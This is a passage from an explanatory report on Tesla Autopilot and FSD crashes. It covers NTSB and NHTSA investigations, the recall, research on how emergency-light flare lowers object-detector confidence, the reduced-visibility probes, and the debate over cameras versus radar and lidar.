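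Days earlier, Autopilot had steered towards the same spot, and Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The repetition is strong evidence that something about the place caused the error, as with the billboard that kept stopping Andy Weedman's car. Huang's earlier correction also supports Tesla's claim that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. But he knew where the system failed and was still not ready for it on the day he died, when a strategy game was active on his phone.

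According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed. The NTSB attributed the severity of the driver's injuries partly to the crash cushion, which California's authorities had not repaired after an earlier collision. This is the only one of the three fatal crashes in which the probable cause includes something the driver assistance system did.

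At its hearing on the case, the board repeated its earlier recommendations to Tesla. It warned that without better safeguards, people would continue to misuse Autopilot "and the risk for future crashes will remain", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*.

### Half a second of warning for a fire truck

Two months before Huang's crash, a 2014 Model S hit a parked fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, at 8:40 in the morning. The truck stood diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights on, because its crew was attending a crash on the other side of the freeway. Nobody was hurt, and the car's logs show in detail how the system failed to stop in time.

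The car had HW1 and software version 17.50.97, and was following a large vehicle at 21 mph (34 km/h). Three to four seconds before the impact, that vehicle moved right to go around the truck. The system then registered nothing ahead, so cruise control accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph (129 km/h). The system registered a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and warned the driver, but emergency braking did not activate. The car hit the truck at 31 mph (50 km/h).

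The car initially had plenty of room to stop. It covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds, and from 21 mph it needed only about 7 metres to stop, braking at 6 metres per second squared. When the warning came, the car was about 7 metres from impact, but it had sped up and needed 16 metres to stop.

The NTSB notes that a vehicle suddenly revealed in this way is difficult for driver assistance systems in general because they have little time to assess it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a camera running at 20 frames a second would capture 60 frames in three seconds. Tesla told the investigators that emergency braking required the radar and camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire truck parked at an angle is an unusual shape, but the investigators had no camera data, so they could not establish whether the shape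 was the problem.

The driver, who said he had been eating a bagel and drinking coffee, never saw the truck. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds, but at that speed its software was set to warn him only after 10 minutes. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on the system, to a design that permitted both, and to his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

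### From 16 crashes to 956

NHTSA began investigating crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles in August 2021, and in June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, the more thorough second stage. By then it had identified 16 such crashes between January 2018 and January 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists 15 injuries and one death in 14 of them. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended people to use Autosteer, so they cannot be blamed on drivers using it on unsuitable roads.

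In most of these crashes the collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and in about half the car began emergency braking. So, unlike at Williston, the system had usually detected something in its path, but too late. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) to travel more than 230 metres.

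The drivers also reacted late, although they were attentive by Tesla's measure. In all 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the driver had their hands on the wheel before the impact but took no evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars had shown no attention warning until the final minute, and four of those had shown none since the driver last engaged Autopilot. Having hands on the wheel is evidently a poor indication of where a driver is looking, as the NTSB had argued after Williston.

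The agency then widened its analysis to 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 467 of them as relevant. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. These two groups offer little evidence about perception. In the remaining 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured at least 49, a figure that seems to cover only the 143 crashes that the agency examined in most detail. The 467 exclude 75 crashes, one of them fatal, on FSD Beta, the test version of FSD.

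NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) measures how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A camera behind the windscreen has much the same view of the road ahead as the driver, so in most of these crashes the system probably had several seconds to detect the hazard. NHTSA attributes such crashes to situations beyond Autopilot's ability to detect and respond, a description that covers both obstacle detection and path planning. The counts therefore do not show how many crashes involved a perception failure.

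One crash in the analysis closely resembles Williston and was also fatal. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. Since 2016, Tesla had replaced the camera system, the computer and the software, and removed the radar. In every generation of Tesla's hardware, the agency found crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all.

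### A recall about attention

Tesla began recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, including every model with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more effective driver warnings and a clearer indication of which mode was active. According to the recall text quoted in Teslarati, the car would also run checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and would suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. None of these measures helps a car detect a trailer or a parked fire truck.

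NHTSA defined the defect as a "weak driver engagement system" in a car that was easy to trust, a combination that led to misuse Tesla could have foreseen. It did not treat each missed truck as a defect, because a Level 2 system is allowed to miss things. This reasoning is sound, and attention is also more practical to regulate, since no manufacturer can prove that its car will detect every obstacle. But the remedy does not improve detection, so it depends on drivers to notice what the system misses. It would help least in a crash like the one in Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been on for less than 10 seconds, or in the 8 crashes in the table where the driver had less than 2 seconds' notice.

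Tesla also worked on perception. By October 2021 NHTSA was asking the company about software updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. A car that recognises the lights can slow down or alert the driver even if it cannot tell what is parked beneath them.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a check on the recall that the agency opened on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed EA22002. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars with the update had already crashed. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera so that it could not see the driver's face, they had found no detectable difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

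The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. They occurred within about five months of the recall, or roughly 4 a month, compared with an average of about 17 a month for the three relevant kinds of crash in the last year of NHTSA's earlier analysis. The lower rate does not establish that the recall reduced crashes, because 20 was a minimum, owners had received the update at different times, and the agency may not have counted the same kinds of crash. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had the update by January 2026, so installation was not a lasting problem. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy worked.

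### What flashing lights do to an object detector

None of these documents explains why Teslas detected parked emergency vehicles so late. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated the flashing lights as a possible cause. The team included several of the Ben-Gurion researchers who had tested projected images.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 to film a parked car with emergency lights, which were off for the first half of the recording and on for the second. They then ran the video through four publicly available object detectors. With the lights off, the detectors identified the car with confidence scores that stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The researchers chose the second frame because its score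 was so low, so the pair doesn't show how far confidence usually falls.

The effect is not unique to Tesla's camera, because the researchers also found it in footage from a smartphone and from the six other driver assistance systems they tried, including a Level 2 system from an unnamed manufacturer.

The cause is lens flare. Bright light scatters inside the lens, spreading streaks and haze over the picture and changing how the colours of the car beneath the light appear. Because emergency lights flash, the distortion varies from frame to frame. The researchers confirmed the link by measuring one set of lights with an optical sensor. The lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate.

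Feldman and colleagues tried three published trackers, and none made up for the lost detections, possibly because the gaps were too long. The hypothetical tracker described earlier runs at 20 frames a second and drops an object after five consecutive misses. If the score stays low for half of each flash cycle, that tracker misses seven or eight frames in a row and drops the object.

With the lights flashing, the scores varied widely in darkness but stayed high in daylight. One set of lights barely lowered a detector's scores, but with another set, a fifth of them fell below 0.4.

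### The proposed fix and its gains

Existing software for removing flare from photographs hardly improved the detectors' average confidence, and in some cases lowered it, although it can make a picture look better to a person. Feldman and colleagues therefore built a system called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame and passes the result to a copy of the detector that the researchers had retrained on night scenes with emergency lights added. The original detector still receives the unaltered frame, so the system keeps anything it would have detected before. A final step combines the two sets of results.

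The researchers tested the flare removal and the retrained detectors on videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube.

| Detector | Average confidence, original | Average confidence, with fix | Scores above 0.5, original | Scores above 0.5, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

The fix helped least with SSD, the detector that produced the fall from 0.98 to 0.03. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, so nearly all of the gain came from better training pictures and required no extra computing time. This is encouraging for carmakers, who have far more footage of real emergency vehicles than the researchers did.

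The reported measures cover only confidence in cars that were really there, not false detections. A detector that gave higher scores to everything would also have done well on them, but it would make the car brake for shadows more often. Combining two detectors adds to this risk because the system may accept a false detection from either one. Before putting such a system in a car, engineers would need to know how often it detects a vehicle on an empty road.

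### A candidate cause for the crashes

The researchers reported their results to NHTSA and Tesla. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. That description fits the tape and stickers better than it fits emergency lights. The researchers do discuss malicious use of such lights, but a fire engine at a crash scene is an ordinary part of traffic, and drivers must legally respond to it.

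The study ran video from a Model 3 through public detectors that Tesla is not known to use, so it did not test Tesla's own detector. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that the crashes may have had other causes. Flare is therefore a possible explanation, but their results do not establish why any Tesla crashed.

If flare from the emergency lights made detection intermittent, it could have delayed a response until the car was very close, which would match the last-second warnings in NHTSA's 16 crashes. But the lights flashed about 1.3 times a second and the average scene was visible for 8 seconds, so a detector would have had about ten chances to register the vehicle between flashes. Flare could have hidden the vehicle for that whole time only if the detector's confidence scores stayed low between flashes or the software required an unbroken detection longer than the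 gaps between them.

Flare also poorly explains the Culver City crash, which happened in daylight, and it cannot explain the crashes in Williston, Delray Beach or Mountain View, which involved no emergency vehicle. Even if flare had caused all 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, most of NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes would need another explanation. Tesla is best placed to test the idea, because it could run its detector on any footage it has from the 16 crashes and check whether the scores fall with each flash.

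## What happens when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view?

When glare, fog or dust obscures the road, a driver using FSD relies on the system to detect that its cameras' view is too poor and to warn them early enough. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. The agency opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars. Tesla has updated the function that detects poor visibility, but estimates that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

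### Telling an empty road from a hidden one

An object detector cannot establish on its own that the cameras' view is obscured. If fog lowers the confidence score for a van below the detection threshold, the detector's output is the same as for an empty road. The system therefore has to assess the image itself, for instance by measuring its contrast or how much of it has turned white. Another clue would be a vehicle that disappears from view without having left the lane.

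Fog weakens contrast steadily with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, *V*, as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. At a distance *d*, the remaining fraction is then about

e^(−3*d* ÷ *V*)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a van keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 5% at 100 metres and 0.25% at 200 metres. Airborne dust has a similar effect. Software could estimate the visibility from cues such as how far ahead the lane lines remain distinct.

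Glare can begin within a second, as a car comes over a hill or out of a tunnel, and it may hide only part of the picture. The software may have no gradual change to measure. It could still predict some glare from the time and the car's position and heading, which determine where the sun will appear.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla how long each step of its function takes:

- from the moment something obscures the view until the system recognises it
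- from recognition until the system decides whether FSD should stay on
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until FSD switches off

The agency also asked how the car brakes and steers when FSD switches off, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. A delay before the alert leaves the driver less time to respond.

### How far a car travels during the warning

At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers 63 metres during a two-second warning and 156 metres during a five-second one. Suppose a stationary vehicle is ahead, and the driver takes 1.35 seconds to react (the upper figure Jing and colleagues used for the sticker test) and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car travels 42 metres before the brakes come on and another 82 metres before it stops, or 124 metres in all.

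A driver who gets the alert five seconds before reaching the vehicle stops with about 32 metres to spare. With two seconds' warning, only 20 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the vehicle at about 61 mph (98 km/h). A driver who notices the alert at once needs almost exactly four seconds' warning to stop in time. If the driver takes an extra 1.5 seconds to notice it, even five seconds' warning is too short, and the car hits the vehicle at about 29 mph (47 km/h).

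A collision is easier to avoid when the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle is travelling at 50 mph (80 km/h), the gap closes at only 20 mph, and a two-second warning is nearly enough to prevent a crash.

In thick fog the driver may not be able to see the vehicle ahead either, so they would have to slow down based only on the alert. A driver who can see 60 metres ahead can stop within that distance only if they are travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) or less. An alert that comes when the obstacle is already close does little good in fog, and a car that slows down by itself as the view gets worse would be much safer. Handing over to the driver makes more sense in glare, since a person can lower the sun visor or put on sunglasses and may then see better than the camera.

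### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The evaluation covered 2,410,002 cars at the time.

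A 2021 Model Y killed the pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Notebookcheck reports that in two of the other crashes a Model 3 collided with another car, in Nipton, California, in January 2024 and in Red Mills, Virginia, in March 2024. Neither account gives the FSD version or the hardware generation.

NHTSA requested those details in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 5 November. It also asked how many visibility alerts each car had produced on the drive and how long before the crash the last one came. NHTSA was concerned that drivers might not know they had to decide whether conditions were suitable for FSD. Tesla sells the system for any type of road, so a driver could easily assume it also suits any weather.

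NHTSA has since narrowed the alleged defect from a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which would include driving into something hidden by fog, to a failure to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver. The Autopilot recall rested on similar reasoning. But by the arithmetic above, a car could give a two-second alert, which would satisfy a loose reading of "warn", and still crash at high speed. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it said it would assess whether drivers get "sufficient time to respond", which is a stricter and more useful test.

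NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026. NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. On that schedule, it would decide by about September 2027.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the new stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Press accounts differ on the injuries. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, reports two injury crashes in addition to the fatal one, probably because the agency's table lists two "injury incidents", although the next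 line gives the number of injuries as one.

None of the nine crashes came to light through an owner's complaint to NHTSA. The agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list such complaints, is empty. Owners complained far more often about phantom braking, which is unsurprising because drivers feel unnecessary braking every time it happens, but cannot tell that FSD failed to recognise a patch of fog unless something goes wrong. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the function usually works.

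### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses to the agency then revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the system had not detected the impaired view or had warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

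Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different failures. FSD may have no evidence of a vehicle it never detects, but when a vehicle it has been following disappears, it has evidence that either the vehicle has left the lane or the cameras can no longer see it. Treating the road as clear at that point is dangerous because the car may speed up, as the Tesla in Culver City did when the vehicle ahead moved aside. In fog, a car could do the same while the vehicle ahead is still there. NHTSA's summary does not include the number of crashes of each type or whether any of the cars accelerated.

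These crashes are stronger evidence about ordinary driving than the artificial fog in Rober's video, because nobody chose the conditions to defeat a camera. They involve FSD rather than Autopilot. But NHTSA has published few details of each crash, so outsiders cannot check how poor the visibility was or whether an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

### Tesla's update

Tesla first developed degradation detection when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a second document with that title, closed the preliminary evaluation and describes what Tesla did after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to the agency seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved version of degradation detection the following day.

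The timing strongly suggests that the crash, or the need to report it, prompted the update, though NHTSA gives both dates without stating a cause. Engineers often learn from crashes what their tests missed, so starting work on the update after a crash is not in itself a failing. The seven-month delay before that work began is harder to defend if Tesla already knew what had happened.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have prevented the crash only if the driver had used the extra time. Electrek reasonably took the estimate to mean that the update would not have helped in the other six. Tesla had an incentive to present its own work favourably, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

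As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not tell which crashes involved the old function and which involved the new one, or whether the update made any difference. It was nonetheless concerned that the function fails "both as originally deployed and later updated". Tesla also said gaps in its data labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes, so there may have been more than nine.

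### What NHTSA asked about "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests. One concerned an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

NHTSA asked Tesla for internal communications about why its staff wrote the "Radar Saves Us" document and how they reviewed it, the supporting technical reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the document's name had never appeared in public before NHTSA's letter. The document is not public, and its title is not evidence of what Tesla found.

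Whatever that document contains, NHTSA's other requests could produce more useful evidence. The agency has asked for any tests that Tesla carried out in poor visibility before and after switching to cameras alone. It has also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those distances to repeat the stopping calculation above. For example, if FSD can detect a stationary car at only 80 metres in a given fog, it should not be driving at 70 mph in those conditions.

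### Direct photon counting

According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which "eliminates the degradation" caused by glare. The name suggests that the neural network works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image.

Photon counting could make a camera much more resistant to glare without eliminating the problem. In an invented example, a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processing that produces the picture turns everything above 3,000 white. A pale truck at 3,300 in front of a bright sky at 3,600 is invisible in the picture but still distinct in the raw readings. If direct sunlight raises both readings to 4,095, no software can recover the difference.

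Using raw readings is likely to help less in fog. When only 0.25% of an object's contrast remains, the object differs in brightness from its background by at most about 10 steps on the same scale, and sensor noise may hide that difference. Raw readings might let the software detect a van somewhat further away, but the fog has already scattered most of the light that would have shown the van's outline. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA describes it, was only about glare, while the investigation also covers fog and dust.

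NHTSA asked Tesla which hardware generations and FSD versions use the technique, and requested all of Tesla's tests of it in reduced visibility. For every crash, Tesla must also say whether the car had the technique and whether it would have improved detection. The answer about detection would be the most informative, although it would again be Tesla's assessment of its own product.

### A yellow alert without a chime

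In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Losing the chime probably matters more than the new colour, because a driver watching the road, as Tesla requires, can hear a chime without looking away but may take a second or more to notice a message on the screen.

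There can be good reasons for a quieter alert. If the function checked the image once a second and wrongly reported poor visibility once in every 10,000 checks, the driver would get a false alert about every 2.8 hours of driving and might stop paying attention to it. Using a mild message for slightly reduced visibility and a loud one for a severely obscured view would address this. It is unclear from NHTSA's question about the alerts whether Tesla had such a distinction in mind.

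NHTSA also asked about two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asked how many of their training examples show fog, glare or dust, what threshold they use, and how often they produced true and false positives and negatives. These questions suggest that both are trained classifiers, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as an object detector. In another request, NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more misses.

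A driver who believes public claims by Tesla and Musk about FSD also has less reason to take over when a yellow message appears. NHTSA listed 15 public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's manuals warn that the system may not work as intended in such conditions.

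Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and late or incomplete ones could cost it up to $27,874 a day. As of early December, no answers appear to be public and no recall appears to have followed in this case. Tesla may have answered privately, since companies can ask the agency to keep business information confidential.

### Bad weather in newer versions of FSD

Tesla has kept changing how FSD deals with poor visibility. According to release notes reproduced by Tesla Oracle, version 14.2 added automatic washing for the narrow-field front camera, but only on the 2026 Model Y. Washing helps with dirt on the glass in front of the camera, but not with fog. Version 14.3.8, released on 26 August 2026, upgraded the vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. According to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), the upgrade improves understanding in "rare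 and low-visibility scenarios".

Version 15 began reaching early-access users on 21 November 2026, with a wide release planned for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). It has a new vision encoder, and its driving features are for HW4 cars. Tesla says the new version chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather and avoids deep standing water (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*).

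Choosing a lower speed may be the most valuable of these changes. Slowing from 70 to 45 mph cuts the stopping distance, including the driver's reaction, from 124 metres to about 61. It also protects a driver who misses the alert. But the car can adapt its speed to fog only if it recognises the fog, and NHTSA doubts that ability. The published accounts of version 15 do not mention a change to the visibility alert. HW3 cars, which are also under investigation, do not get the new driving features.

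The update also replaces the simple on-screen graphics with Reality View, a realistic scene that the driving network generates as the car moves. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, notes that kerbs and lane markings sometimes shift and change shape in it. Reality View would be worth testing in fog. If it becomes visibly vague when the cameras see little, it could warn the driver, but if the network fills the gaps with plausible scenery, the driver may think FSD sees more than it does.

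Tesla says version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions, or how often a driver has to step in, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out that the company has not given the starting figure or the driving conditions. Because most people rarely drive in fog, an average over all driving could improve that much even if performance in fog hardly changed. Tesla's published crash statistics don't show how well the system handles fog either, since the company acknowledges in *Article 39*, its web page of FSD safety data, that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather or lighting.

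## Would radar, lidar or other sensors have prevented these failures?

A prototype with lidar stopped for Mark Rober's painted wall, and radar might have tracked vehicles that Teslas lost in fog. Neither sensor could have corrected the misreading of the taped speed limit sign, because only a camera can read a number. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, arguing that conflicting sensor readings make a car less safe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and several carmakers argue that cameras alone are not enough. The record does not settle the dispute, since Teslas have hit crossing trucks both with and without radar.

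### What each sensor measures

Unlike a camera, ultrasonic sensors, radar and lidar measure distance directly. Each sends out a signal and times its echo. If the signal travels at speed *c* and the echo returns after time *t*, the object is at a distance

*d* = ½ × *c* × *t*

An ultrasonic sensor uses sound, which travels at about 340 metres per second, so the echo from a kerb 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return. Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser light, and their echoes from a van 100 metres away return in less than a millionth of a second.

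| Sensor | What it measures | Typical range | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour | Up to about 250 m in Teslas | No direct distance; glare, fog, darkness, dirt |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Distance | A few metres | Useful only at parking speeds; cannot detect objects almost touching it |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed | Up to about 250 m | Coarse outlines; stationary objects; very heavy rain |
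| Lidar | Distance and shape | 80 to 160 m in 2016, more today | Fog; no colour; highest cost |

The older ranges come from *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 paper on sensor security by Yan, Xu and Liu. Lidar has improved since then. RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the carmaker Rivian, gives a range of 900 feet (274 metres) for his company's lidar in an interview quoted by ACDC, a member of a Rivian owners' forum.

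Radar's main advantage is that it measures speed directly. An approaching object squeezes the returning waves together and raises their frequency by

Δ*f* = 2*v* ÷ λ

where *v* is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. For a car radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the shift is about 15,000 cycles per second, which the radar can measure almost at once. A camera has to compare several frames to estimate speed.

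Radar has most difficulty with stationary objects. A stopped van, a road sign and a bridge all approach at the car's own speed, so radar cannot tell them apart by speed. It may not be able to tell them apart by position either. If a radar can only place an echo to within 4 degrees, that angle covers 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, or about two lanes, so the echo could come from a van in the car's lane or a sign beside the road. Engineers have often made the software discount stationary echoes so that the car does not brake for signs and bridges. Newer radars with finer resolution reduce this problem.

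Fog hardly weakens radar, because fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the radar's wavelength. Large raindrops are about as big as the wavelength, and Yan and colleagues warn that heavy rain can seriously shorten radar's range. Waymo (2020) says its radar measures speed even in rain, fog and snow. Both can be right if radar loses range in heavy rain but still does better than a camera.

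Lidar is less useful in fog because its light pulses have to cross the fog twice. In the earlier example of fog with 100 metres of visibility, only about 5% of the light that a van at 50 metres would normally return reaches the sensor. That may be enough, and the Lexus in Rober's video did stop in the artificial fog. Radar is still the better backup for a camera in fog, though lidar is better in darkness or when the camera faces a flat picture.

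### How the software settles a conflict

Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one description of the scene. In an example from Carrier Management (2019), satellite positioning sometimes places a car inside an office building, and the navigation software uses other data to correct its location to the road.

When two sensors measure the same quantity, the software can average them and give more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a camera places a van at 54 metres, give or take 4, and a radar places it at 50 metres, give or take 1. A common method divides each reading by the square of its uncertainty, adds the results and rescales them:

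(54 ÷ 16 + 50 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 16 + 1 ÷ 1) = 50.2 metres

Averaging the two sensors' readings does not help when the radar detects a van and the camera detects nothing. As with the projected pedestrian, braking only when both detect an obstacle causes more misses, and braking when either one does causes more false alarms. The software does better if it accounts for how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions.

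Take an invented set of 100,000 doubtful scenes, of which 5,000 contain a real obstacle. The radar registers 90% of the obstacles, but also registers something in 5% of the empty scenes. The camera registers something in 1% of the empty scenes. It misses 1% of the obstacles in clear air and 80% in fog. If the two sensors make their errors independently, these are the scenes in which only the radar registers an obstacle:

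| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a real obstacle | 45 | 3,600 |
| Empty scenes | about 4,700 | about 4,700 |
| Chance that the radar is right | 1% | 43% |

The car should follow the camera in clear air but slow down in fog, because there the radar is right nearly half the time. This requires the software to detect fog, so good fusion needs the same degradation detection that NHTSA suspects of failing in Teslas. If the software missed the fog, it would use the clear-air figures and discard a correct radar warning.

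### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In August 2025 Uber's chief executive said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that he thought this was the right solution. Elon Musk disagreed. Teslarati reported that he wrote, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," and asked which should take priority when lidar or radar data conflicts with the cameras' data. He also said that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer, and that contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. But Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, though still with an employee behind the wheel.

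Contention between sensors is a real problem when one of them often gives false alarms. In clear air, the hypothetical radar above is wrong 99 times out of 100 when it contradicts the camera, and a team could reasonably decide that it isn't worth keeping. But removing the radar ends the disagreement without improving the camera, and in fog it also removes the only sensor that had detected 3,600 real obstacles.

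Tesla also argues, in Electrek's (2022) summary, that roads suit drivers who use eyes and brains, so a car should use cameras and neural networks and not let radar data "pollute the system". Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told a conference in January 2026 that "the cameras have enough information already" and that the problem was extracting it, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim*.

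Elluswamy is right about some of the failures. The hills painted on the wall grew faster in the image than real, distant hills would have, and the trailer at Williston was in clear daylight, so better software could have detected both from the camera images. He is wrong about thick fog, where almost no light from a distant vehicle reaches the camera. Human drivers show that sight is enough for human-level driving, but they also crash in fog.

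Tesla says that Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar have matched or beaten earlier ones with radar in active safety ratings, Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. These ratings come mostly from test tracks in good visibility, so they are weak evidence of how the cars perform in fog. Tesla was cautious at first, and limited Autosteer to 75 mph (121 km/h) in cars without radar until May 2022.

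Musk has also objected to lidar on cost, calling it "a fool's errand" and an expensive, unnecessary sensor in 2019. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* says that the exact figures are commercially sensitive, but that cameras are certainly cheaper and a Tesla robotaxi could cost a fraction of what Waymo's cars cost. Cost is a good reason to leave lidar out of a mass-market car, but a much weaker reason to drop radar, and no reason to switch off radars that customers' cars already had.

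Musk's position on radar was once less absolute. When Tesla dropped radar, he told Electrek that a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that none existed, according to *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also reports that several are now on the market. If Musk's reason was the quality of the radar, Tesla should reconsider its decision.

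### The case for more sensors

Waymo takes the opposite view in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026): "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." It uses lidar to detect shape, cameras to read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar to measure speed and to detect objects in poor visibility. According to CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), Waymo's newest vehicles clean their own cameras and rely on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited.

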